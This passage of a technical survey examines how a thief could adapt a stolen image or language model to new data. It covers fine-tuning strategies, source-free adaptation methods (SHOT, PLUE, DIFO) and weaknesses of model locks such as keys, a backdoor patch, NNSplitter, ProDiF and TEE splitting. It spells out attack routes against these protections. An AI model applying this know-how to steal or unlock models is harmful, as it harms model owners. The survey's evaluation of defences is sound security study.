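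In practice, a network with few trainable parameters often needs few examples. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset without learning anything that applies to new examples, and freezing most of the weights reduces its capacity to do so. But having few trainable parameters does not guarantee that few examples are enough. Kratsios and colleagues state that their result limits the number of retrained values, not the amount of target data or the total computation.

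The layer-by-layer findings about images may not apply exactly to language models. Neyshabur and colleagues note that text and image transfer differ in the data, the pre-training methods and how far the new task departs from the old one. The LoRA and intrinsic-dimension results are more direct evidence that a thief could adapt a stolen language model with few resources.

### When the old features stop helping

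A model trained on the right kind of image may still have learned a task that doesn't suit the new one. *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on prostate MRI scans. ProFound had learned to fill in hidden parts of about 5,000 scans. ProViCNet had learned to tell image patches apart, using scans from 4,401 patients and guided by biopsy-confirmed tumours. The researchers fine-tuned both models on five tasks and measured how far their features moved from their pre-trained state.

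ProFound's features changed very little when it was fine-tuned to correct distorted images (a distance of 0.0057), a task much like its original training. They changed much more when it was fine-tuned to grade suspected cancer (0.8034). Pre-training on about 5,000 scans improved the grading score only slightly, to 0.6340 from 0.6203 for the same network trained from scratch. (The paper calls this score specificity in one place and sensitivity in another.) ProViCNet's features, by contrast, changed least for outlining tumours and most for correcting distortion.

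The savings in computing time also varied. Fine-tuning ProFound to correct distortion took 6.4 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20.7 hours to train a model from scratch. For grading, fine-tuning took 9.9 hours instead of 13.8.

The models had a larger advantage over specialised networks on tasks where fine-tuning had changed their features less, with a correlation stronger than −0.8 for each model. Each correlation is based on only five tasks, and a thief could not use the measure to choose a target, because it requires fine-tuning first. The paper also describes ProFound's feature extractor as frozen during fine-tuning, so it is unclear how its features could have changed.

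The amount of target data sets another limit. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, worked this out exactly for a simplified network, with no non-linear steps and unlimited source data. After pre-training, they froze its features and trained only the output layer. Rearranged slightly, their formula for the error on the target task is

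L = (1 − ν) × [1 − α² × (1 − 1/(1 + χν)²)]

Here ν is the number of target examples divided by the number of input values, α is the similarity of the two tasks, and χ is how strongly pre-training emphasised the pattern it found. An error of 1 means the network has learned nothing, and training from scratch gives an error of 1 − ν. The figures below come from the formula with α = 0.8 and χ = 10.

| Target data, ν | Error from scratch | Error with pre-training | Reduction |
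|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

With no target data, a pre-trained network has useful features but has not learned how to use them for the new task. A small amount of data is enough to learn this, and the benefit of pre-training peaks early. With more data, a network trained from scratch catches up. If the tasks are unrelated, α is zero and pre-training gives no benefit with any amount of target data.

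Lauditi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a non-linear network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Pre-training on 10,000 images from two classes reduced the error on two other classes when the network had only 200 images of them. The advantage shrank as the amount of target data increased.

Pre-training can also make the result worse than training from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. In the simplified network, this happens if pre-training is so intense that it leaves only one pattern. The error then cannot fall below 1 − α², or 0.36 when α is 0.8, however much target data the thief collects. Training from scratch does better once ν passes 0.64. Too little source data can cause the same problem, because the network learns chance patterns in its training set along with the real one. A thief who fine-tunes all the layers has a better chance of avoiding negative transfer,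 since the features can change.

It is hard to predict which stolen model will suit a new task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, review the scores proposed for predicting this, including measures of the distance between domains. They cite a comparison of scores across hundreds of thousands of transfers, in which no score was best throughout and the ranking changed with the models, datasets and test procedure. A thief can instead adapt the stolen model and compare its performance with that of a model trained from scratch.

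## How does a thief adapt the model with labelled or unlabelled data?

Before fine-tuning, a thief with labelled target data decides whether to keep the owner's classifier head or give it new random weights, and whether to train only the head or the whole network. Hong and colleagues use all four resulting strategies as standard attacks on protected models. The strategies' short names use "FC" (fully connected) for the last layer.

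| Strategy | Head at the start | What the thief trains | What stays of the owner's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct-FC | Owner's | Head only | All the features, and the old head as a starting point |
| direct-all | Owner's | Whole network | All the weights, as a starting point |
| initFC-FC | Random | Head only | All the features |
| initFC-all | Random | Whole network | The features, as a starting point |

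### Choosing a strategy when there are labels

Keeping the head makes sense when the classes stay the same, but the old head is of little use if they change. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, found that a model trained on MNIST digits classified 79.7% of USPS digits correctly before any adaptation. With a random head, it would have started at about 10%.

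Training only the head suits a thief who has few labels and a stolen model whose features already separate the new classes. With 256 features and 65 classes, the head has only 16,640 weights (plus one offset per class). Training it takes little compute, because each image's features stay fixed and the thief can compute them once and store them. The method works even with a model compiled for a phone, which can't do backpropagation, provided the thief can read its features.

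Training the whole network can also repair features that don't suit the target, but it takes more memory and usually more labels. If the new head starts with random weights, it causes most of the early errors, but training changes the features in response to them too. A common precaution is to change the old layers more slowly. Liang and colleagues, for example, gave new layers a learning rate ten times that of the pre-trained ones. A thief short of memory could use LoRA instead of training every weight.

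*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) compared three of the strategies on an unprotected model. The researchers trained CAFormer, an image classifier, on ten ImageNet classes, then adapted it to CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes. Without adaptation, it scored 9.3% on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
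| Trained from scratch | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% |
| direct-all | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% |
| initFC-all | 43.1% | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| initFC-FC | 13.5% | 28.5% | 44.5% |

Keeping the old head made almost no difference here, as expected with new classes. Freezing the features lowered the score by about 40 points. The head-only score is 18 points below training from scratch, though Deng and colleagues describe the two as close. The head-only score was still rising when training stopped, so a higher learning rate or more passes might have narrowed the gap.

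The 22-point gain over training from scratch probably overstates the benefit of using the stolen model. Deng and colleagues' from-scratch network reached only 62.7% with 25,000 images, half of the CIFAR-10 training set. In the DeepSteal experiments, a different network reached 72.68% with 4,096 images and no stolen weights.

### SHOT: keeping the head and retraining the features

A thief without labels can't train a new head. Wang and colleagues mention the reverse option of keeping the head and fitting new features to it. Liang and colleagues' method, SHOT (source hypothesis transfer), does this.

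The thief has no source data, so they can't check directly whether the target features resemble the source features. SHOT uses the head's answers as a substitute. On source images, a good classifier is confident about each image and gives different answers for different images. SHOT retrains the feature extractor until the head behaves in the same way on target images:

1. Copy the stolen model and freeze its head.
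2. Run every target image through the copy and give each one a provisional label, called a pseudo-label.
3. Train the feature extractor for one pass through the images.
4. Return to step 2, for up to 15 passes in total.

Write pₖ for the probability that the model gives to class k for an image, p̄ₖ for the average of pₖ over all target images, and ŷ for the image's pseudo-label. The training minimises

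L = mean(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ) + Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ + β × mean(−log p_ŷ)

The means are taken over the target images. The first term is the entropy of each prediction, which is zero when the model gives one class all the probability. The second rewards variety across the dataset. A model that labelled every digit a 3 with full probability would have a first term of 0, the best possible value, but its second term would also be 0, which is the worst possible value for that term. Predicting all ten digits equally often would lower the second term to −log 10, or about −2.3. The last term pulls each prediction towards the pseudo-label, with a weight β of 0.3 in most experiments and 0.1 for digits.

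SHOT chooses each target image's pseudo-label by comparing the image with the other target images, because the model's own top answers are unreliable in a new domain. It computes a centre for each class by averaging all the images' features, weighted by the probability that each image belongs to the class. Each image then takes the label of the nearest centre, measured by the angle between the image's features and the centre.

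In this invented example, a thief has three images, each showing a 1 or a 7, and the extractor converts each image into two numbers.

| Image | Features | Head's answer | Similarity to the centre for 1 | Similarity to the centre for 7 | Pseudo-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 98% a 1 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 88% a 7 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 7 |
| C | (3, 2.8) | 55% a 1 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 7 |

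The centre for 1 is the weighted average of the three feature lists, with weights 0.98, 0.12 and 0.55, which gives (3.45, 1.15). The centre for 7 uses weights 0.02, 0.88 and 0.45, which gives (1.71, 2.89). The head gives image C a slightly higher probability of being a 1, but C lies closer to the centre for 7, so its pseudo-label is 7. SHOT then recomputes the centres from the pseudo-labels alone, which moves them to (4, 0) and (2, 2.9), and reassigns the labels. C now has a similarity of 0.73 to the centre for 1 and 0.98 to the centre for 7, so it stays labelled 7. If C is really a 1, recomputing the centres has made the error worse.

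Liang and colleagues measured what each part of the method contributes on Office-Home, a collection of about 15,500 images of everyday objects. It has 65 classes in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. The unadapted model averaged 60.2% accuracy over the twelve possible transfers between domains. Training for confidence alone lowered this to 55.5%, but adding the variety term raised it to 70.5%. Adding pseudo-labels raised it only to 71.8%, so most of the gain came from combining the confidence and variety terms.

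On digits, SHOT raised the MNIST model's accuracy on USPS from 79.7% to 97.9%, 0.1 points below a network trained with all the USPS labels. The labelled attack by Zhou and colleagues reached 93.35%. The two methods used different networks, but SHOT could also learn from all of the roughly 7,300 USPS training images because it needed no labels. A thief may get better results with thousands of unlabelled images than with a few hundred labelled ones.

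Liang and colleagues trained the original models themselves, with features chosen to make adaptation easier, which a thief can't arrange. But SHOT also raised the accuracy of a standard ImageNet model, trained by someone else, from 69.7% to 83.3% on Caltech photographs, so this preparation is not essential.

The variety term assumes that the target classes are about equally common. If the target contains only some of the owner's classes, Liang and colleagues drop this term and discard centres with very few images. With 25 of the 65 Office-Home classes, that version raised accuracy from 62.8% to 79.3%. If the target has extra classes, SHOT can set aside the images with the most uncertain predictions as "unknown" but can't identify their classes.

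### PLUE: trusting some pseudo-labels more than others

SHOT gives every pseudo-label the same weight, including the wrong ones. PLUE, the method in Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023), *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimates which ones to trust. It finds the target images with the most similar features, averages the model's predictions for them, and uses the top class as the pseudo-label. The weight of that label in training is

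w = exp(−H / log C)

where H is the entropy of the averaged prediction and C is the number of classes. If all the neighbours confidently agree, H is zero and the weight is 1. If their average is spread evenly over every class, the weight falls to about 0.37.

PLUE also uses negative learning. Instead of training the model directly towards the pseudo-label, it picks one of the other classes at random and trains the model to give that class a low probability. Suppose there are twelve classes and a truck is wrongly pseudo-labelled "car". Ordinary training would push the model towards "car" every time, while negative learning would push it away from "truck" only when it picks that class, which is one time in eleven.

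Neighbours are only useful if images with similar features belong to the same class. PLUE therefore trains the extractor to give two altered versions of an image similar features and to give different images dissimilar ones. Separating two images of the same class would do harm, so PLUE does not separate any pair that shared a pseudo-label at least once in the last few passes. It uses earlier passes because an image with a wrong pseudo-label now may have had the right one before.

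Litrico and colleagues tested PLUE on VisDA-C, where the source is 152,000 computer-generated images and the target is 55,000 photographs in twelve classes. Neighbour voting alone reached 52.3% accuracy. Separating the features raised this to 78.9%, then adding negative learning raised it to 82.1%, leaving out same-class pairs to 85.8%, and adding the weights to 90.0%. SHOT scored 83.0% in the same comparison.

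PLUE does not always outperform SHOT. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Frozen Multimodal Foundation Model* (Tang, Su and colleagues, 2023) lists PLUE at 85.8% and SHOT at 88.6% on Office-31, a much smaller collection of office objects. This may be partly because small datasets offer fewer good neighbours.

### DIFO: getting help from a free model

Both methods use only the information in the stolen model and the target images. Tang and colleagues' DIFO adds CLIP, a free model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a bicycle".

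DIFO alternates between adjusting CLIP to the task and training the stolen copy. It first tunes CLIP's text prompts, with the weights frozen, so that CLIP's predictions and the copy's become more informative about each other. Tang and colleagues measure this by mutual information, which does not assume that either model is right. DIFO then trains the copy to match the adjusted CLIP, with a loss term that spreads predictions over the classes, as in SHOT. It also stores both models' past predictions, mixes them in random proportions, and steers the copy towards the few classes that the mixture ranks highest. The thief can discard CLIP afterwards.

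On Office-31, the unadapted model scored 78.6%, SHOT 88.6% and DIFO 92.5%. But much of DIFO's improvement comes from CLIP, a model that anyone can download. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation with Vision-Language Prior* (2026) reports that an improved version, DIFO++, beat plain CLIP by 13.0 points on Office-31, 8.4 on Office-Home and 7.6 on VisDA-C. Those margins combine the benefits of the stolen model and the adaptation. A thief could also adapt CLIP to the target images without stealing anything, so the stolen model's own contribution may be smaller.

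For a thief without labels, the stolen model has an advantage over an ordinary ImageNet model because it already has a classification head for the thief's classes. CLIP removes that advantage for any class it can recognise from its name, such as a bicycle.

### Results on the standard benchmarks

| Method | Free model used | Office-Home | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model, unchanged | None | 59.6% | 46.6% |
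| SHOT | None | 71.8% | 82.9% |
| PLUE | None | not given | 90.0% |
| DIFO | CLIP | 83.1% | 90.3% |
| ProDe | CLIP | 84.5% to 86.2% | 91.6% |

*Collaborative Learning with Multiple Foundation Models for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives the Office-Home scores for the unchanged model and SHOT, and the lower score for ProDe, a 2025 method that also uses CLIP. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) gives the higher ProDe score, obtained with a version of CLIP that divides images into smaller patches, and the VisDA-C scores for DIFO and ProDe. DIFO's Office-Home score comes from *A Source-Free Approach for Domain Adaptation via Multiview Image Transformation* (2026). The remaining scores come from Liang and colleagues and Litrico and colleagues.

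The same pattern appears on DomainNet-126, which has 126 classes in four image styles. *A Tale of Two Experts* (2025) lists accuracies of 68.1% for SHOT and 85.0% for ProDe. *ProS2T* (2026) reports that new runs of DIFO and ProDe came close to the accuracy in the original papers, so the gains don't depend on one team's code.

A real thief might get lower accuracy than these results. On Office-Home and VisDA-C, Liang and colleagues test SHOT on the same unlabelled images it adapts to, and accuracy on later images could be lower. Average accuracy can also hide a drop in one class. On VisDA-C, SHOT raised accuracy on trucks from 8.0% to 58.2% but lowered it on cars from 67.6% to 57.3%. A thief with no labels would have to label a small test set to detect this drop.

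### What each procedure costs

| Procedure | Target data | Main computation | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the head | Labelled, often few | One pass for features, then a small layer | Features |
| Train the whole network | Labelled, usually more | Repeated training of all layers | All weights |
| SHOT | Unlabelled | Repeated training of the extractor, plus clustering | All weights |
| PLUE | Unlabelled | As SHOT, plus a slowly updated second copy and stored features | All weights |
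| DIFO | Unlabelled | As many steps for CLIP's prompts as for the copy | All weights, and CLIP |
| Outputs alone | Unlabelled | Queries, then training a new network | Answers only |

Adapting a model without labels saves more labelling than computing. On VisDA-C, adaptation takes 15 passes through 55,000 photographs, or 825,000 training steps on single images. Liang and colleagues' original training took at most about 1.4 million, not counting the earlier ImageNet training. The thief also has much less data to copy, since the model takes up 173 megabytes and the source dataset about 7,900.

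### Adapting from the answers alone

A thief who can only query a model has to train a substitute on its answers. The method is the same as in ordinary query theft, except that the queries are the unlabelled target images. One query per image is enough to start, which means fewer than 4,000 queries on average for an Office-Home domain.

The answers are only as accurate as the unadapted model, so about four in ten would be wrong on Office-Home and more than half on VisDA-C. The thief therefore needs a further stage to correct them. Because the thief has full access to the new network, they can apply the same ideas to it as SHOT or PLUE: confident but varied predictions, clustering, or votes among neighbours. *Distill and Fine-tune*, by Liang, Hu and two colleagues, takes a two-stage approach and is cited in *Attracting and Dispersing* (2022). *Dual Moving Average Pseudo-Labeling for Source-Free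 Inductive Domain Adaptation* (2022) cites another method for the same situation, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues.

The thief also has to supply a good feature extractor for the new network, probably a free one. An online service can make the attack harder by limiting queries or returning only the top class without probabilities. A model that runs on the thief's phone doesn't have these protections, so the thief can query it for free and without limit, even if its weights are in a form the thief can't train.

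## Do locks that disable a stolen model also stop its reuse on new data?

Most locks that disable a stolen model do not stop its reuse on new data. A lock makes a copied model give wrong answers unless the user has a secret key or runs the model on a particular device. Researchers usually judge a lock by how badly the locked copy does at its original task. But a small fault can ruin a network's answers while leaving almost all of its features intact, and a thief who fine-tunes the copy on new data may repair the fault without looking for it.

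### Locks that need a key or a device

The simplest lock encrypts the weights. But a phone has to decrypt them to run the model, and Sun and colleagues' tool copied models from memory at that moment. Later methods therefore build the key into training, so that even decrypted weights are useless without it.

Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava proposed a lock of this kind in 2020. *Non-Transferable Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) explains that the key comes from the hardware fingerprint of one device, so only someone with that device can use the model. Zhou and colleagues say that accuracy drops sharply when a thief runs the copy elsewhere. They object that the method focuses on the source domain and does not by itself reduce transferability, but they did not test it.

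Some device checks protect the device instead of the model. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, Chen, Fu and colleagues describe DeepAttest, which lets a manufacturer control what runs on its hardware. A device with DeepAttest runs only models that have that device's fingerprint in their weights. A thief can avoid this check by running a copied model on an ordinary computer.

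MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, apply the key to the images. They divide each image into small blocks and alter every block in the same secret way. They can shuffle the values in a block, invert about half of them (so dark becomes light), or encrypt about half of them. The owner trains the network only on altered images, and an authorised user alters each new image with the same key before classifying it.

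With 4-by-4 blocks and shuffling alone, a CIFAR-10 classifier scored 92.58% with the right key and an average of 20.23% with wrong ones. Combining all three alterations lowered these scores to 90.50% and 10.60%. An unlocked network scored 95.45%.

To test reuse on new data, MaungMaung and Kiya then locked networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes, aiming to produce a model that needed no key.

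| Lock on the stolen model | Accuracy after training a new last layer | Accuracy after training the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.85% | 90.60% |
| Encryption | 52.29% | 86.18% |
| Inversion | 36.70% | 83.52% |
| Shuffling | 44.14% | 83.46% |
| Shuffling and inversion | 37.67% | 82.40% |
| Shuffling and encryption | 37.00% | 79.67% |
| All three | 26.47% | 71.10% |

When the thief retrained the whole network, a lock with one alteration lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points, and a lock combining all three lowered it by 19.5. MaungMaung and Kiya accept that the locked models "were still transferable". The losses were much larger when the thief retrained only the last layer, probably because the earlier layers' features suited altered images and needed to adjust to ordinary ones.

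MaungMaung and Kiya didn't train a model from scratch on the same data for the same time as a comparison, and they don't say how many CIFAR-10 images the thief had. If the thief had the full training set of 50,000, stealing the model did not improve accuracy, because ordinary training on that set reached 95.45%. The theft could only have saved time, since ordinary training took 200 passes through the data. The table is good evidence that useful features survive these locks, but it doesn't show how much they would help a thief with few labels.

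A thief can also try to work out the key. MaungMaung and Kiya started with a random key, swapped two entries at a time, and kept each swap that improved accuracy on labelled images. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 80.97% against encryption alone. The encrypted values carry almost no information, so the thief mainly has to find which positions the network ignores. The same search reached only 25.66% against shuffling and 11.00% against the combination.

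### A lock based on a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden pattern that changes a model's answers when it appears in the input. Attackers usually plant backdoors to cause mistakes, but *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released December 2025) uses one that the model needs to answer correctly. The pattern is a 3-by-3 patch generated from the authorised device's fingerprint. The owner trains the network on patched images with correct labels and unpatched images with random wrong labels.

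On CIFAR-10, a protected ResNet-18 scored 94.13% with the patch and 6.02% without it. The second score is below the 10% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network still gets some information about the right class and uses it to avoid the right answer. Yang and colleagues' plot of the features also suggests this. Without the patch, the classes are badly mixed but still form faint groups. They conclude that the network has learned to tell the classes apart.

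Yang and colleagues also attacked their own lock by searching for any small patch that restores accuracy. This raised the ResNet-18's score to 94.26%, slightly above the authorised score, although the paper's text gives 91.84% for what appears to be the same test. The search used labelled test images, so the result may be a little high. A thief who found such a patch could also add it to images from a new domain, but the researchers did not try this.

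To stop the attack, the researchers added random noise to the training images so that a small, clean patch would no longer unlock the model. The recovered patch then gave only 14.18% accuracy, but authorised accuracy fell to 78.48%. The loss was larger on other datasets, and few owners would accept it for their own customers. Authorised accuracy fell from 98.55% to 62.75% on German traffic signs and from 53.03% to 18.52% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

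Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning test used too few images to rule out that the model's accuracy would recover with more. They trained a protected model on 100 ordinary images for ten passes, and its accuracy without the patch stayed below 1%. When MaungMaung and Kiya retrained their own locked CIFAR-10 models with a wrong key, accuracy was only 10% to 14% with 100 images, but it rose to 41% to 55% with 1,000 and 83% to 87% with 10,000. Yang and colleagues also didn't fine-tune their model on a new domain.

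### Why altered weights leave the features usable

NNSplitter (Zhou, Luo, Ren and Xu, 2023) gives the clearest evidence that disabling a model is different from preventing its reuse. The owner changes a small set of important weights in the copy held in ordinary memory, and uses a trusted execution environment (TEE) to store the information needed to undo the changes. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) chooses which weights to change.

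Zhou and colleagues tested NNSplitter as a comparison for ProDiF. NNSplitter cut the source accuracy of three digit classifiers to between 8.87% and 12.31%, about the same as guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the disabled copies on 5% of the training data from another digit dataset. Across the six pairs of datasets, the copies' accuracy averaged only 0.46 percentage points below that of unprotected ones. The largest loss was 1.01 points, from MNIST to SVHN.

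*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) puts the share of weights that NNSplitter alters at 0.002%, which would be about 560 in a network with 28 million weights. Changing so few can disable the network because each layer passes its errors to the next. Suppose one altered weight in the last layer adds 1,000 points to the score for "3", whatever the image shows. The network then calls every digit a 3 and classifies only about 10% of images correctly. Its features still separate the ten digits well, and a thief who replaces the last layer removes the fault.

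An altered weight deeper in the network is harder to remove, but fine-tuning can reduce its influence or make later layers insensitive to it. Fine-tuning starts with the other 99.998% of the weights unchanged. The thief doesn't need to know which weights were altered, because training on labelled data adjusts whatever weights contribute to the errors.

A more careful thief could look for the altered weights first. Zheng and colleagues describe a way to do this from an earlier paper, *GroupCover*. The weights of a trained layer form a smooth curve when sorted by size, while altered weights tend to form visible clusters. A thief who finds the clusters can retrain those weights and keep the rest. NNSplitter's results on new digits suggest that ordinary fine-tuning works without this step.

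### How ProDiF tries to damage the features

ProDiF also changes a small set of weights and relies on a TEE to correct them. The main difference is that the owner chooses the changes by simulating a thief who fine-tunes the copy on another domain.

The owner doesn't know which domain the thief will choose, so ProDiF creates synthetic ones, called auxiliary domains. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. ProDiF then adds random numbers to the compressed version and reconstructs a different-looking image with the same label. Varying the size and spread of the random numbers produces some domains closer to the source than others.

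Next, ProDiF looks for filters that behave similarly in the source and auxiliary domains. A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network moves across an image to detect a pattern. Its outputs over many images have a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures their spread. For each filter, ProDiF computes

d = |μ_S/σ_S − μ_D/σ_D|

where S is the source domain and D is an auxiliary domain. The transferability score of filter c, in a layer with K filters, is

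α_c = K × [1/(1 + d_c)] / Σₙ [1/(1 + dₙ)]

The scores in a layer average 1, and a higher score means the filter's output changes less between domains. For example, if a layer had three filters with d values of 0, 1 and 3, their scores would be 1.71, 0.86 and 0.43. ProDiF averages each filter's score over the auxiliary domains and selects the highest-scoring filter in each layer. In Zhou and colleagues' pictures, these filters mostly respond to the edges of objects.

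The selected filters in VGG-11, the digit network, contain about 20,000 weights, or 0.07% of the total. ProDiF first changes them to make the model fail at its original task, then refines the changes in two alternating stages:

1. A simulated thief starts with the changed weights W′ and fine-tunes the whole network on training images from auxiliary domain i. This gives an update ΔWᵢ that makes the error on those images as small as possible.
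2. The owner applies that update and measures the error on other images from the same domain. The owner then adjusts only the selected filters to make this error as large as possible:

maximise Σᵢ λᵢ × L(W′ + ΔWᵢ)

Here L is the error after the simulated attack and λᵢ is the importance of domain i. The domains include the source domain, so the copy remains bad at its original task. Researchers call this bi-level optimisation because finding how to do the most damage requires solving a second problem, how the thief will repair that damage.

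Authorised users get the original accuracy because convolution is linear. Ordinary memory holds a selected filter with altered weights W + ΔW, where ΔW now stands for the owner's change. For an input X, this filter gives (W + ΔW) ∗ X. The TEE stores ΔW, computes ΔW ∗ X and subtracts it, which leaves the correct output, W ∗ X. The stored changes take up 79 kilobytes for VGG-11 and 133 kilobytes for ResNet-50, a larger image classifier. ARM's TrustZone, a common TEE in phones, has about 3 to 5 megabytes of memory.

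The next table averages Zhou and colleagues' results for the digit datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on the source digits | Accuracy on new digits after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected copy | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Copy protected by NNSplitter | 10.4% | 89.5% |
| Copy protected by ProDiF | 10.7% | 15.3% |
| Trained from scratch on 5% of the data | 76.8% | 76.8% |

ProDiF lowered accuracy on the new digits by an average of 74.65 points. When Zhou and colleagues chose filters at random instead of by transferability, the drop was 14.95 points smaller, at about 60 points, so most of the effect doesn't depend on finding the filters that transfer best.

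Planning for the thief's response matters much more. In a simpler version without this planning, the owner and the simulated thief took turns adjusting the same weights on the real target data, each undoing the other's last step. The thief made the last adjustment and ended only 2.16 points below an unprotected copy, even though the owner in this version knew the target domain.

### Does ProDiF protect as much as it appears to?

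A thief can train from scratch instead of using the copy, so the most ProDiF can remove in these tests is 13.09 points. It appears to remove all of them, since the protected copies scored below the from-scratch baseline for every pair. NNSplitter removed 0.46 points, about 4% of that maximum.

The most accuracy a lock can take from a thief depends on the task. A stolen, undefended STL10 classifier reaches 82.19% on its original task, while a network trained from scratch on 5% of the STL10 data reaches only 19.11%. Disabling the stolen copy could therefore lower the thief's accuracy by up to 63 points. A free ImageNet model fine-tuned on the same few images would probably beat 19.11% easily, which would reduce the loss.

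The simulated attack may also be weaker than a real one. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a protected copy of an MNIST network on USPS, accuracy was 22.27% after training only the last layer and 17.88% after training the whole network. The same architecture reached 82.96% when trained from random weights on the same amount of data. The architecture and data were therefore good enough, and the attack failed because training from the altered weights got stuck.

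Other training settings might restore the locked copy's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues considered five learning rates, but they used one training algorithm and stopped when accuracy had not improved for three checks in a row. A copy that needs a long time to recover would look permanently broken under that rule. They conclude that ProDiF works "regardless of how attackers fine-tune", but in their appendix they limit the result to a specific training algorithm.

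ProDiF alters one filter per layer, and most layers of VGG-11 have hundreds. A thief who knows this could attack the lock more directly by trying to find the altered filters, reset them to random values and fine-tune the rest. Even without finding them, the thief could keep some of the copied layers and replace the others. Zhou and colleagues tried neither approach, so it is unknown whether the other filters would still be useful.

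The correction step might leak the secret too. If the corrected outputs return to ordinary memory in readable form, a thief with access to a working device can see the layer's input X and its output before and after correction. The two outputs differ by ΔW ∗ X, so each observation gives the thief an equation for the unknown ΔW. The largest selected filters in VGG-11 have 4,608 weights, so a few thousand suitable equations could be enough to solve for one filter. Hiding the values with random masks would prevent this, but Zhou and colleagues don't describe any masking and leave the details of the TEE to other work.

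Zhou and colleagues compare ProDiF with non-transferable learning (NTL), which trains a model to fail outside its source domain, but the two methods were not tested under the same conditions. The six scores they list for NTL after transfer are identical to those Wang and colleagues published for NTL models without any fine-tuning, whereas ProDiF's scores come from copies that a simulated thief had fine-tuned. The average drop of 78.50 points that Zhou and colleagues list for NTL is therefore the gap between unprotected models that were fine-tuned and NTL models that were not. In Wang and colleagues' figures, where neither set of models was fine-tuned, the average drop for the same pairs of source and target domains is 47.3 points. The comparison probably makes NTL look better against ProDiF than it should.

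The other, smaller problem is that the main results give 13.15% for a protected SVHN model adapted to USPS, while the comparison of optimisation methods gives 10.10%. The second figure and its margin of error match the main result for SVHN to MNIST, so it may be a copying mistake. Correcting it would change the average drop in that comparison from 76.12 to 75.11 points and leave the 74.65 unchanged.

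### Splitting a model between a TEE and open memory

NNSplitter and ProDiF keep the full network in open memory and use the TEE for small corrections. Other designs run whole parts of the network inside the TEE and the rest on the device's much faster graphics processor. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) sorted these other designs into five groups and attacked one design from each.

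| What the TEE protects | Design tested | Setting used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Layers near the output | DarkneTZ | The last layer |
| Layers near the input | Serdab | The first four layers |
| The largest weights | Magnitude | 1% of the weights |
| Random middle layers | SOTER | 20% of the layers, with the others multiplied by a secret number |
| Non-linear steps | ShadowNet | All of these steps, with scrambled convolution weights outside |

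These designs assume that the exposed part gives a thief little more than the ability to query the model. Zhang and colleagues point out that owners usually start from a public pre-trained model and fine-tune it on private data. A thief can download the same public model, or one like it, and use it to fill the gaps:

1. The thief copies everything outside the TEE and works out the network's architecture.
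2. The thief fills the hidden part with the matching part of a public model.
3. The thief sends the device some images, fewer than 1% as many as the owner trained on, and records its answers.
4. The thief trains the assembled network on those answers.

This works partly because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, as Neyshabur and colleagues found, so the public weights are a good first guess at the hidden ones. The similarity also helps a thief undo simple scrambling. Zheng and colleagues explain that weights scaled by SOTER's secret multipliers still point in the same direction as their public counterparts, so a thief can match the two and work out the multipliers.

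Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on the five split designs with an attack on a model hidden entirely in a TEE, where the thief sees only the predicted labels. The attacks on the split designs were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as the attack on the hidden model, and an attack on a completely exposed model was 4.24 times as accurate. The split designs therefore removed only about 10% to 15% of the accuracy a thief gains when a model is fully exposed rather than fully hidden.

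Zhang and colleagues could not find a single setting that fixed this in every case. Hiding more of the network improves security, but the amount needed varied with the model and dataset, so an owner would have to repeat the search for each new model. They attribute the problem to owners splitting the network only after training it, when the private data may already have influenced weights throughout.

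These attacks copied the model's original task and did not adapt the model to a new domain. Some of the designs look even weaker against adaptation. DarkneTZ, as tested, hides the last layer, which a thief with new classes would replace anyway. Serdab hides the first four layers, but early layers are the most general part of a network, and Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two transfer almost perfectly between tasks. A thief could take early layers from a free model and fine-tune the whole network to fit the parts together. It is still unknown how well such reuse would work against either design.

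### Exposing only what is already free

Zhang and colleagues respond with TEESlice, which divides the model before training. The owner adds small private pieces, called slices, to a fixed public backbone and trains only the slices on the private data. The slices start large enough to reach high accuracy, and the owner then removes as many as possible without noticeably reducing accuracy. The remaining slices run inside the TEE, and the public backbone runs outside.

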